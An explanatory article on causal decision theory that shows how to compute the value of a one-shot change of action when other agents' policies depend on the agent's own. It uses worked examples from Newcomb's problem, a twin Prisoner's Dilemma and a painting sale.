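# Evaluating a one-shot change of action in causal decision theory when other agents' behaviour depends on your policy

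## What is being evaluated and the ideas it rests on

In causal decision theory, an agent should compare its available acts by what each would cause, and give no weight to what an act merely indicates. This is easy to apply to most decisions. It is harder when other parts of the world behave in ways that depend on how the agent tends to behave, as with a forecaster who has studied the agent or a twin who thinks the same way. To evaluate departing from its usual behaviour just once, the agent must decide what else to suppose would be different, which might include the forecast, the twin's choice or its own choice tomorrow. Different answers give the same act different values, and sometimes lead to opposite advice.

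### Expected utility and policies

A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so it is better not to study. The student overlooks that studying changes the chance of passing.

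A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, assigns numbers to the case of a student deciding whether to study. If the student studies, which is dull, passing has utility 1 and failing has −8. If the student has fun instead, passing has utility 5 and failing has −2. The chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Not studying is better whether the student passes or fails, so studying can only have the higher expected utility if the probabilities vary with the act. Everyone in the dispute described below accepts that they should, but they disagree about whether the link between act and outcome has to be causal.

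A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action, and π₀ is the agent's own policy. A pure policy puts all the probability on one action, while a mixed policy spreads it over several, as when an agent cooperates nine times in ten. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, allow mixed policies partly because agents often have some means of randomising. The distinction between act and policy matters here because a single act can vary while the policy stays the same. For example, an agent that cooperates nine times in ten and happens to defect today still has the policy it had yesterday.

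### Dependence by prediction and by similarity

Newcomb's problem (Nozick 1969, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*) is the standard case of dependence by prediction. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone.

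| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the dependence comes from the agents' similarity. Two prisoners in separate cells must each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). In the textbook chapter's version, both serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Whatever the partner does, confessing means a shorter sentence. But the prisoners think alike and know it, so each has good reason to expect the other to make the same choice, although neither can influence the other's choice.

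Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. He rewrote the prisoners' choice with Newcomb's payoffs: each may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner takes the place of the predictor. Lewis pointed out that the prediction can come before, during or after the choice, provided that the agent cannot affect it. One way to predict a person's choice is to build a replica of them, put it in a replica of the situation and watch what it does. Another person who thinks similarly is already a rough replica.

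The replica can be very rough and still make the two main decision theories disagree. Lewis measured the prediction's reliability as the average of the probability that it is right if the agent takes the thousand and the probability that it is right if the agent declines. He found that, with utility proportional to money, the theories disagree whenever this average is above 50.05%. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

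Cooper and colleagues treat both predictors and twins as dependants, which are parts of the world whose policies depend on the agent's policy. The formal model in the next section starts from this idea.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

Evidential decision theory, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. The agent treats its own act as evidence and updates its beliefs about everything correlated with it, which is called act-level conditioning here. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent is 95% confident that the predictor has predicted its choice correctly, the textbook chapter gives an expected utility of 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each prisoner is 80% confident that the other will choose the same way, the expected utility, measured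 in years of prison, is −2.4 for silence and −4 for confession. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box and staying silent.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and confessing. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, ask what would happen if the agent performed each act. They weight outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, I would get a million". Since the act has no influence on the forecast, the probability q that the box would be full is the same for either act. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000, which is 1,000 more for every value of q.

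Causal decision theory has several other formulations. Some philosophers doubted that such conditionals always have a truth value. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads. Brian Skyrms therefore avoided using them. He listed the possible states of everything outside the agent's influence, computed the act's expected utility under each, and averaged the results using probabilities that do not depend on the act. David Lewis averaged instead over complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the act. Causal decision theorists maximise a quantity that Joyce (1999) calls an act's efficacy value. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, thought that the versions share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis. They give the same advice in ordinary cases, including Newcomb's problem.

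The short argument for the causal side is that taking both boxes dominates, because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. The textbook chapter adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, and an agent who already knows this has little need to wait for the advice. The student who refused to study also used dominance, but wrongly, because studying influences the result. In Newcomb's problem, the act does not influence what is in the opaque box. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the columns are independent of the acts, and the two theories disagree about whether causal independence is enough or whether the columns must also be uncorrelated with the acts.

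Evidential theorists can point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, that people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and that everyone knows this beforehand. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* answers that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million. The predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally, so irrationality was, in his word, "pre-rewarded". But Lewis admitted that this would not persuade an opponent. He tried to construct a case in which a predictor rewards whichever choice evidential theory condemns, and found it contradictory, because once the agent expects a large enough reward for a choice, evidential theory approves of that choice. So evidential theorists can never predict that choosing rationally, by their own standard, will leave them poorer, and they may go on treating poverty as a sign of error. Lewis called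 it a standoff. Causal theorists have kept working on a reply. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth one creates over the long run, which may differ from the wealth one ends up with.

The dominance argument compares acts while holding the contents of the box fixed, whereas the argument from riches compares two kinds of people, each facing a box that the predictor filled with that kind of person in mind. A causal theorist can accept both comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes such a position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor gets to work, but still irrational to one-box afterwards. The first verdict seems to be about policies and the second about acts, so they do not appear to contradict each other.

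Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also finds no consensus and partly blames authors who leave their models vague. He proposes writing both theories in the language of causal models, which also supplies the notation for a one-shot change of action.

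### Setting a variable from outside

Ice cream sales rise and fall with crime, presumably because hot weather raises both. As Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) remark in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, common sense suggests that intervening on sales would do little to crime. The do-operator is a notation for supposing such an intervention. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) starts with a model in which a separate function determines each variable from its causes. To compute the effect of do(X = x), one replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) shows that, on a diagram of the model, this removes exactly the arrows that enter X. The arrows leaving X remain, so its effects still respond to it.

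The same operation can be expressed in terms of probabilities. Without an intervention, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Setting a variable by intervention removes that variable's term from the product. The result is called the truncated product, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use it to define the do operator in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

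Newcomb's problem needs only three variables for the purpose: the agent's disposition, its act and the prediction. The disposition causes the act, and it also causes the prediction, because the predictor studied the agent beforehand. No arrow runs between act and prediction. The ordinary product is

P(disposition, act, prediction) = P(disposition) × P(act | disposition) × P(prediction | disposition)

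and the truncated one drops the middle term:

P(disposition, prediction | do(act)) = P(disposition) × P(prediction | disposition).

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the agent is equally likely to have a one-boxing or a two-boxing disposition, and the act and the prediction each match the disposition 90% of the time. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of a one-boxing disposition from 50% to 90%, because the act is evidence about the disposition. The probability that the predictor expected one box therefore rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Intervening with do(one-box) removes the term linking act to disposition. The probability of a one-boxing disposition then stays at 50%, so the probability that the predictor expected one box stays at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

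| | Chance the box is full, if one-boxing | Chance the box is full, if two-boxing | Expected utility of one-boxing | Expected utility of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 82% | 18% | 820,000 | 181,000 |
| Using do(act) | 50% | 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |

If the agent starts out 99% sure that it has a one-boxing disposition, the expected payoffs calculated with the do-operator rise to $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing. The agent's belief about its disposition changes how much it expects to win, but not the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing.

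*Conditioning and Intervening*, by Glymour and Meek, argues that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists comes down to whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. If the agent regards its choice as an intervention from outside, conditioning on that intervention already gives the causal answer. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this seems to credit agents with a freedom from prior causes that almost nobody thinks robots have, even though robots still face decisions. His objection has force against a theory of what choosing is, but much less against the do-operator as a device for computing a counterfactual, which is how Cooper and colleagues use it. One can ask what would follow if a machine's output were different and its program unchanged, without supposing that the machine could depart from its program.

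### Four things that might vary

The do-operator specifies how to vary something while leaving its causes unchanged. The analyst still has to choose what to vary, and when an agent has a policy, there are four candidates.

The smallest thing to evaluate is a single act. Cooper and colleagues ask what would happen if the agent took a particular action now, in its present state, with nothing changed at any other time and without treating the act as evidence of what anyone does elsewhere. This is called a one-shot change. In the three-variable example, it changes the act but not the disposition or the prediction.

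A larger change covers every act that comes from the same policy. An agent that will face Newcomb's problem every day for a year might suppose that it takes one box only today, or that it changes its policy and takes one box every day.

The evaluation also involves the dependants' policies. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who is right 75% of the time and so fills the box with probability 0.75 for a committed one-boxer and 0.25 for a committed two-boxer. If the predictor's behaviour shifts with the agent's policy, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

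The last kind of response comes from other agents with aims of their own. A rival, a customer or an opponent at cards who learned that the agent's policy had changed might choose a new policy in reply. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, has no preferences among the outcomes and only matches its forecast to the agent.

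## How to compute the value of one changed action

The smallest of these changes is a different act on one occasion. To compute its value, an analyst needs to know who acts in each situation, where each act leads, and how everyone would act if nothing changed. Cooper and colleagues provide a format for describing decision problems in these terms. Once a problem is in that format, computing the value of a one-shot change takes a few lines of arithmetic.

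### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem in this format consists of states, which are the situations that can arise, and rules for moving between them. Someone acts in the current state, which leads to another state, until play reaches a terminal state, where nobody acts and the agent receives its utility. The table lists these parts, with examples from Newcomb's problem with the 75% accurate predictor.

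| Part | What it specifies | In Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The situations that can arise | The predictor makes its forecast; the agent faces a full box; the agent faces an empty box; four outcomes |
| Terminal states | Where play ends | The four outcomes |
| Starting distribution, P₀ | The probability of starting in each non-terminal state | Play always starts with the forecast |
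| Dependants, numbered 1 to n | Who or what acts | The predictor and the agent |
| Index function, i | Which dependant acts in each non-terminal state | The predictor makes the forecast, and the agent acts in the other two states |
| Actions, A | The available acts | One box or two (for the predictor, forecasting one or two) |
| Transition function, T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | A forecast of one box leads to a full box, and a forecast of two leads to an empty one |
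| Utility function, u | What each terminal state is worth to the agent | $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 |
| Dependence function, F | Each dependant's policy, for every policy the agent might have | If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor forecasts one box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p |

The dependence function has one component for each dependant, so dependant j's policy is πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀). We write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

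The agent appears among the dependants, alongside the predictor. Strictly speaking, π₀ is only an input to the model, and the agent acts in a state through a dependant with the same policy as its own. This dependant's dependence function is the identity, so Fⱼ(π₀) = π₀. The same is true of an exact copy of the agent, and of a twin who always has the same policy but wears shoes of a different colour. The model treats them all alike because it describes how dependants act but not what they see.

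An agent has one policy for all the states in which it acts. This suits Newcomb's problem, where the agent cannot see into the opaque box and so cannot condition its choice on the contents. Cooper and colleagues also describe an extension for agents that observe different things in different states. The policy then has a separate set of probabilities for each observation, and the analyst varies one set at a time while holding the others fixed.

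All dependants choose from the same set of actions. Any problem can meet this condition after some relabelling. If a dependant has too few actions, the analyst adds duplicates of the ones it has. If it has too many, the analyst splits its state into a series of states, each of which settles part of the choice.

The dependence function F does not specify why a dependant's policy varies with the agent's. F could be the same whether a predictor had watched the agent for years or read its genes. The reason makes no difference for a one-shot change, because no policy changes.

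### How play proceeds

Play begins with the agent's policy, which the dependence function F maps to a policy for every dependant. Chance then selects a starting state according to P₀. The dependant assigned to that state draws an action from its policy, and chance selects the next state according to T. These two steps repeat until play reaches a terminal state. Because F takes the agent's whole policy as input and is applied once, before anyone acts, nothing that happens during play, including an unusual act by the agent, can change the dependants' policies.

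The calculation relies on two assumptions. One is that play ends with probability 1, whatever policies the dependants have and whichever state it starts from. The assumption must cover every starting state because a one-shot change may lead to a state that the existing policies would never reach. Play may still revisit states before it ends.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected length of play is then finite. If no dependant randomises, there is some number of steps, t, within which play has at least an even chance of ending from any starting state. If the dependants randomise among k actions, each must give at least one action a probability of 1/k or more. The chance that they all keep to such actions for t steps is therefore at least 1/kᵗ, and the chance that play ends within t steps is at least 1/(2kᵗ). If play continues beyond that, it has at least the same chance of ending in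 the next t steps, and so on, so on average it lasts at most 2t × kᵗ steps. This bound is usually a gross overestimate.

The other assumption is that, given the policies, each draw of an action or a next state is independent of earlier draws. A dependant that acts twice and cooperates with probability 5/6 each time will cooperate both times with probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36. If its two acts always had to match, that probability would be 5/6, even though the probability of cooperating on each occasion would still be 5/6. Independence also means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so a state has the same value however play reached it. Cooper and colleagues show that their results fail without this assumption.

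### The calculation

The value of a one-shot change takes six steps to compute.

1. Fix the agent's existing policy, π₀.
2. Compute all the dependants' policies, F(π₀), once.
3. Find the continuation value V(s) of every state, which is the expected utility from that state onward when everyone follows those policies.
4. In the state of interest, s, replace the action that the dependant would have drawn with the action under evaluation, a.
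5. Average the continuation values of the states that a might lead to, weighting each by its probability.
6. Subtract V(s), which is the value of not deviating.

In the third step, the continuation value of a terminal state is just its utility. For any other state, write π(a | s) for the probability that the dependant acting there takes action a. Then

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

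If play never returns to an earlier state, the analyst can start from the terminal states and work backwards. If it can return, the analyst solves a system of linear equations, one for each non-terminal state. The system has exactly one solution because play is assumed to end.

The fourth and fifth steps give the expected utility of taking action a in state s:

E[u | do(a), π₀], starting from s = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

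Here the do-operator replaces a single draw from a policy. The continuation values on the right come from the third step, before the change, so they are the values when everyone, including the agent, follows their existing policies from the next state onward.

Events can still change when the policies are held fixed. If pressing a button leads to a state in which a guard acts, whatever the guard does there is an effect of pressing the button, and the calculation includes it. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the guard has a different policy because the agent is the kind of agent that presses buttons.

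A deviation can also be random. If γ(a) is the probability of taking action a on this occasion, the value is the average over the actions:

E[u | do(γ), π₀], starting from s = Σₐ γ(a) × Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

If γ is the policy the dependant in that state already has, this is the formula for V(s), so V(s) is the right amount to subtract in the last step. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so a random deviation is never worth more than the best single action.

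In their appendix, Cooper and colleagues give a more general formula for the value of deviating from existing policies π to other policies π′. The printed formula is missing a prime in the transition to the next state, which uses π instead of π′, so it gives the value of not deviating, whatever π′ is. The continuation values should use π. The proof that follows has the primes in the right places.

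In the Newcomb example, the calculation gives two-boxing its usual $1,000 advantage in both of the agent's states. Changing the forecast from two boxes to one is worth $1,000,000, the difference in continuation value between facing a full box and an empty one. Cooper and colleagues give the same two figures for an agent that might be facing the real boxes or might be in a simulation the predictor runs to make its forecast. One-boxing loses $1,000 if the boxes are real and gains $1,000,000 in the simulation. An agent that cannot tell which state it is in has to average these values, weighted by the probability it assigns to being in each state (its self-locating beliefs).

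An invented example shows how to deal with a state that can recur. Somebody selling a painting can take $4,000 from a dealer, take $4,800 from a collector, or send the painting to auction. At auction it has a 1/4 chance of selling for $10,000, a 1/4 chance of being ruined on the way and fetching nothing, and a 1/2 chance of coming back unsold, in which case the seller faces the same choice again. The seller's existing policy is to toss a coin between the dealer and the auction. If utility is proportional to money, the continuation value satisfies

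V = ½ × 4,000 + ½ × (¼ × 10,000 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × V),

so V is about $4,333. Sending the painting to auction this time is worth 2,500 + ½ × 4,333, or about $4,667, which is $333 more than not deviating. Selling to the collector is worth $4,800, a gain of $467. On this policy, the collector's offer is the best one-shot change.

### Dorothea and Theodora

In the painting example, the seller is the only dependant. Cooper and colleagues use a harder example throughout their paper, a variant of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent, Dorothea, has robbed a bank with her identical twin Theodora, and the police have caught them. Defecting means testifying against the other twin. Theodora first receives a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories, and then wakes twice to face the decision. She counts as defecting if she defects on either occasion. Dorothea's utilities are as follows.

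| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Because the twins reason alike, Dorothea thinks, in the first of two versions, that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This gives Theodora a probability of cooperating of 1/6 if Dorothea always defects, 1/2 if Dorothea cooperates half the time and 5/6 if Dorothea always cooperates. Theodora's probability is close to Dorothea's when Dorothea's is near 1/2, but Theodora still randomises when Dorothea always chooses the same action.

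The model has two dependants, Theodora with the dependence function above and Dorothea with the identity. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| State | Who acts | Next state after C | Next state after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Th0 | Theodora, at her first awakening | ThC | ThD |
| ThC | Theodora, at her second awakening, having cooperated at the first | DoC | DoD |
| ThD | Theodora, at her second awakening, having defected at the first | DoD | DoD |
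| DoC | Dorothea, after Theodora has cooperated twice | End, utility 3 | End, utility 5 |
| DoD | Dorothea, after Theodora has defected at least once | End, utility 0 | End, utility 2 |

Theodora's decisions come first in the model, but the order does not affect the utilities. Dorothea does not learn what Theodora did, so she has the same policy in DoC and DoD.

Suppose that Dorothea's existing policy is always to cooperate. Theodora then cooperates with probability 5/6 at each awakening. The continuation values follow by working backwards:

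- In DoC, Dorothea cooperates and gets 3.
- In DoD, she cooperates and gets 0.
- In ThC, Theodora cooperates with probability 5/6, so the value is 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 0 = 2.5.
- In ThD, both actions lead to DoD, so the value is 0.
- In Th0, the value is 5/6 × 2.5 + 1/6 × 0 = 25/12, or about 2.08.

The value of each action in each state is then the continuation value of the state it leads to, or the utility if play ends there.

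| State | Value of not deviating | Value of C | Value of D | D compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| DoD | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| ThC | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| ThD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Th0 | 25/12 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

Defecting once gains Dorothea 2 in either of her states, so she does not need to know what Theodora did. The values in Theodora's rows are also measured in Dorothea's utility. If Theodora cooperates at her first awakening and defects at her second, Dorothea loses 3. If Theodora defects at her first awakening, Dorothea loses only 2.5, because Theodora might have defected at the second anyway.

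Theodora randomises, so not deviating is different from cooperating. If she cooperates for certain at her first awakening instead of following her policy, Dorothea gains 2.5 − 25/12 = 5/12, and if she defects for certain, Dorothea loses 25/12. Weighting these by Theodora's probabilities gives 5/6 × 5/12 − 1/6 × 25/12 = 0. The same check works in every state, since the gains and losses from each action must average to zero under the existing policy. If Theodora instead tossed a fair coin at her first awakening, the value would be ½ × 2.5 + ½ × 0 = 1.25, which is 5/6 less than if she did not deviate.

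Theodora's rows give the value of a different act by her, but these values do not by themselves give Dorothea a reason to do anything. Dorothea can use them only if she thinks she might, in some sense, be the one acting in Theodora's states. Since Theodora is not an exact copy of her, Dorothea would also have to work out how her own action translates into Theodora's.

The same steps work for any policy. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, the continuation values are 5 − 2p in DoC and 2 − 2p in DoD, a difference of 3 whatever p is. In ThC the value is 2 − 2p + 3F(p), and in ThD it is 2 − 2p. The value at the start is therefore

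V(Th0) = 2 − 2p + 3F(p)².

The last term is the 3 that Dorothea gains from Theodora's cooperation, multiplied by the probability that Theodora cooperates twice. This formula agrees with the one Cooper and colleagues give for the expected utility of the whole policy, judged before play begins. The two should agree because play always starts in Th0.

| Dorothea's existing policy | Theodora's probability of cooperating | Value at the start | Dorothea defects instead of cooperating | Theodora's first act is D instead of C |
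|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5/6 | 25/12 | +2 | −2.5 |
| Cooperate half the time | 1/2 | 7/4 | +2 | −1.5 |
| Always defect | 1/6 | 25/12 | +2 | −0.5 |

For Dorothea, defecting once is worth 2 more than cooperating, whatever the policy, because nobody acts after her. The value of Theodora's first act depends on the policy, because cooperating at the first awakening helps Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at the second, and the chance of that ranges from 1/6 to 5/6. The procedure therefore has to begin by fixing a policy, since without one a changed act may have no definite value.

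### Common mistakes

When Dorothea's act is changed from cooperation to defection, Theodora's probability of cooperating stays at 5/6. Play reaches DoC with probability 25/36, where defecting yields 5, and otherwise reaches DoD, where it yields 2. The value at the start is therefore 25/36 × 5 + 11/36 × 2 = 49/12, which is 2 more than the 25/12 from always cooperating. The easiest mistake is to apply the dependence function again after changing the act. An analyst who does this treats Dorothea as a defector and lowers Theodora's probability of cooperating to 1/6. This gives a value of 25/12 at the start, so defecting seems to gain Dorothea nothing.

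Zero is the correct figure for comparing a policy of always defecting with a policy of always cooperating, but it is not the value of a single act by someone whose policy is still to cooperate.

Another mistake is to change later acts along with the present one. Dorothea acts only once, so this example uses Theodora. Suppose that Dorothea always defects, which makes Theodora cooperate with probability 1/6 at each awakening. If Theodora cooperates at her first awakening instead of defecting, the value rises from 2 to 2.5, a gain of 0.5. An analyst who also makes her cooperate at the second awakening will calculate a rise from 2 to 5. This apparent gain of 3 is six times too large because it includes the effect of a second change that the first does not cause.

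Sometimes an act does affect what the agent does later, for example if the agent signs a contract or takes a drug. Such an effect belongs in the transition function. Signing the contract leads to a state in which breaking it is expensive or impossible, and the continuation value of that state reflects this. The agent's later acts then differ because the first act led to a different state, while the policies stay the same.

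If a state can recur, it is also a mistake to change the action at every visit. If the seller always sends the painting to auction, the expected value is V = 2,500 + ½V, so V = $5,000. That is $667 more than under the existing policy, whereas sending it to auction once gains only $333. In general, if the correct gain from an action is G and play returns to the state with probability r after that action, changing the action at every visit gains G now, another G with probability r, another with probability r², and so on, for an expected total of G/(1 − r). The mistake therefore multiplies the gain by the expected number of visits, including the present one.

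This never turns a gain into a loss, but it can change which action looks best. Selling to the collector ends the matter, so its gain stays at $467, which is more than the auction's true gain but less than its inflated one. Always going to auction is worth $5,000, which is more than the collector's $4,800, but that is the value of a different policy. If the seller already expects to keep going back to auction, the calculation has to start again from that policy. The continuation value is then $5,000, and accepting the collector's offer loses $200.

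### Action values in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards, uses the same calculation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the state value as the expected return from following a policy from a given state. The action value is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy thereafter. The advantage is the action value minus the state value, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as the benefit of deviating from the policy for the next step only. The state value, action value and advantage are, respectively, the continuation value, the value of do(a) and the gain over not deviating. These definitions are still standard, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses all three.

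A return in reinforcement learning is normally a sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. In the model of Cooper and colleagues, the agent receives a single utility at the end. The two definitions match if every reward before the end is zero and there is no discount. The action value of the auction is then $4,667, because the definition fixes the action only at the first step, and the seller goes back to tossing a coin if the painting returns.

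The correspondence suggests a way to estimate the value of a change without solving any equations. A simulation starts play in the chosen state, forces the chosen action once, and lets everyone follow their existing policies until the end. The estimate is the average utility over many runs. In the twins' case, the simulation would have to keep Theodora's probability of cooperating at 5/6 throughout, however often it made Dorothea defect.

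An ordinary reinforcement learning problem needs no such precaution, because its transition probabilities do not depend on the learner's policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that such a problem always has at least one optimal policy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other. Dorothea's problem is of this kind if Theodora's probability of cooperating is held at 5/6. The optimal policy is then always to defect, which has an expected utility of 49/12. But if Dorothea adopted that policy, Theodora's probability of cooperating would be 1/6, and Dorothea's expected utility would be only 25/12.

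## How this differs from conditioning on the act or on the policy

Dorothea's two figures for defecting, 49/12 and 25/12, are both correct because they measure different quantities. Four such quantities appear in the literature, and two people who both say they are computing "the expected utility of defecting" may be computing different ones.

| Quantity | What the agent supposes | How one could estimate it from similar agents |
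|---|---|---|
| Utility given do(act) | It takes the act this once, and its policy is what it was | Assign them acts at random, in a way no predictor could foresee |
| Utility given the act | It learns that it takes the act | Watch them, and sort them by what they do |
| Utility given the policy | It learns that it has the policy | Watch them, and sort them by policy |
| Utility given do(policy) | Something outside it sets its policy | Assign them policies at random |

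In symbols, these are E[u | do(a), π₀], E[u | a], E[u | π₀] and E[u | do(π₀)]. The last column adapts MacDermott and colleagues' suggestions about the evidence an agent would need for each calculation.

### A graph with the policy in it

The three-variable model of Newcomb's problem had a disposition that caused both the act and the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues make this more systematic. In their graphs every ordinary variable has a second variable above it, its mechanism, which fixes how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's policy. For Newcomb's problem the graph has two chains, both starting from the policy:

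- policy → act → payoff
- policy → forecasting rule → forecast → payoff

As in the three-variable model, do(act) removes the arrow from the policy to the act, so the forecast's probabilities don't change. Conditioning on the act leaves that arrow in place, so the act is still evidence about the policy and the forecast.

Intervening on the policy cuts any arrows into it. This graph has no such arrows, so the change passes down both chains and alters the act and the forecast. For the same reason, conditioning on the policy gives the same answer here.

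Conditioning on the policy differs from intervening on it when the policy and another agent's behaviour have a common cause. MacDermott and colleagues use a twin Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players run the same source code. The code determines each player's policy, and one can understand an intervention on "the agent's policy" in two ways. On the physical reading, it changes what this one copy of the code compiles into. That cuts the arrow from the code to the agent's policy and leaves the twin's policy unchanged. On the logical reading, it changes what the code compiles into everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too, and the graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's.

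The physical and logical readings of the intervention favour opposite actions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a player who defects alone, with 0 for the other. Under a physical intervention, the twin cooperates with a fixed probability q, so cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 2q + 1. Under a logical intervention, both players take the same action, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Conditioning on the policy also gives 2 and 1, on either reading, because learning one's own policy is evidence about the shared code.

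Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, tells an agent to choose as though it were choosing for every instance of its decision procedure. MacDermott and colleagues define it as maximising utility given do(policy), on the logical reading. Its main weakness, they point out, is that nobody has worked out, even in principle, how to learn from experiment what would happen if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere. By contrast, an experimenter can assign acts or policies at random and see what follows. Soares and Fallenstein favour the logical approach but also concede that it has no satisfactory formal theory.

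Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by conditioning on the policy, because their dependence function F does not specify why a dependant's policy varies with the agent's.

### A predictor who is right three times in four

In Newcomb's problem with the 75% accurate predictor, an agent that takes one box with probability p finds the opaque box full with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. Suppose one agent thinks it equally likely that it always takes one box or always takes two, and another knows that it decides by tossing a fair coin. Both have a 50% chance of finding the box full. The table gives expected dollars, first for one-boxing and then for two-boxing.

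| | Unsure which pure policy it has | Knows that it tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Given do(act) | 500,000 and 501,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 |
| Given the act | 750,000 and 251,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 |
| Given the policy | 750,000 and 251,000 | 750,000 and 251,000 |
| Given do(policy), set before the predictor studies the agent | 750,000 and 251,000 | 750,000 and 251,000 |
| Given do(policy), set after the forecast | 500,000 and 501,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 |

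The rows about policies compare always taking one box with always taking two. In general, a policy of one-boxing with probability p is worth

1,000,000 × (0.25 + 0.5p) + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 251,000 + 499,000p.

The coin-tosser's own policy is therefore worth $500,500, and always one-boxing would beat always two-boxing by $499,000.

Act-level conditioning is the only row in which the two agents differ. For the unsure agent, taking one box is strong evidence of being a one-boxer, and so of a full box. The coin-tosser already knows its policy, and the act tells it only how the coin landed. This follows from the assumption that, given the policies, the predictor's draw and the agent's draw are independent:

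P(full and one-box | π₀) = P(full | π₀) × P(one-box | π₀).

Dividing both sides by P(one-box | π₀) gives

P(full | one-box, π₀) = P(full | π₀) = 0.5,

and the same holds for two-boxing. A known policy thus screens off the act from the forecast, meaning that once the agent has taken its policy into account, the act adds no further evidence. An evidential decision theorist who is sure of tossing a fair coin should agree with the causal theorist that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

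However, even a very small doubt about its own policy can lead the agent to one-box under act-level conditioning, because $1,000 is little compared with the million at stake. If the agent thinks 48% and 52% are equally likely values of p, its probability of one-boxing, act-level conditioning favours two-boxing by $200. With 47% and 53%, it favours one-boxing by $800. In general, if the agent's beliefs about p have mean m and variance v, conditioning on one-boxing rather than two-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 0.5 × v/(m(1 − m)).

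The other extreme is an agent certain that it always takes one box. The do-operator gives it $750,000 for one-boxing and $751,000 for two-boxing, but the agent cannot condition on two-boxing, because that act has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as a general problem for evidential theory. Conditioning on the policy avoids the problem as long as F is defined for every policy, including those the agent is sure it does not have.

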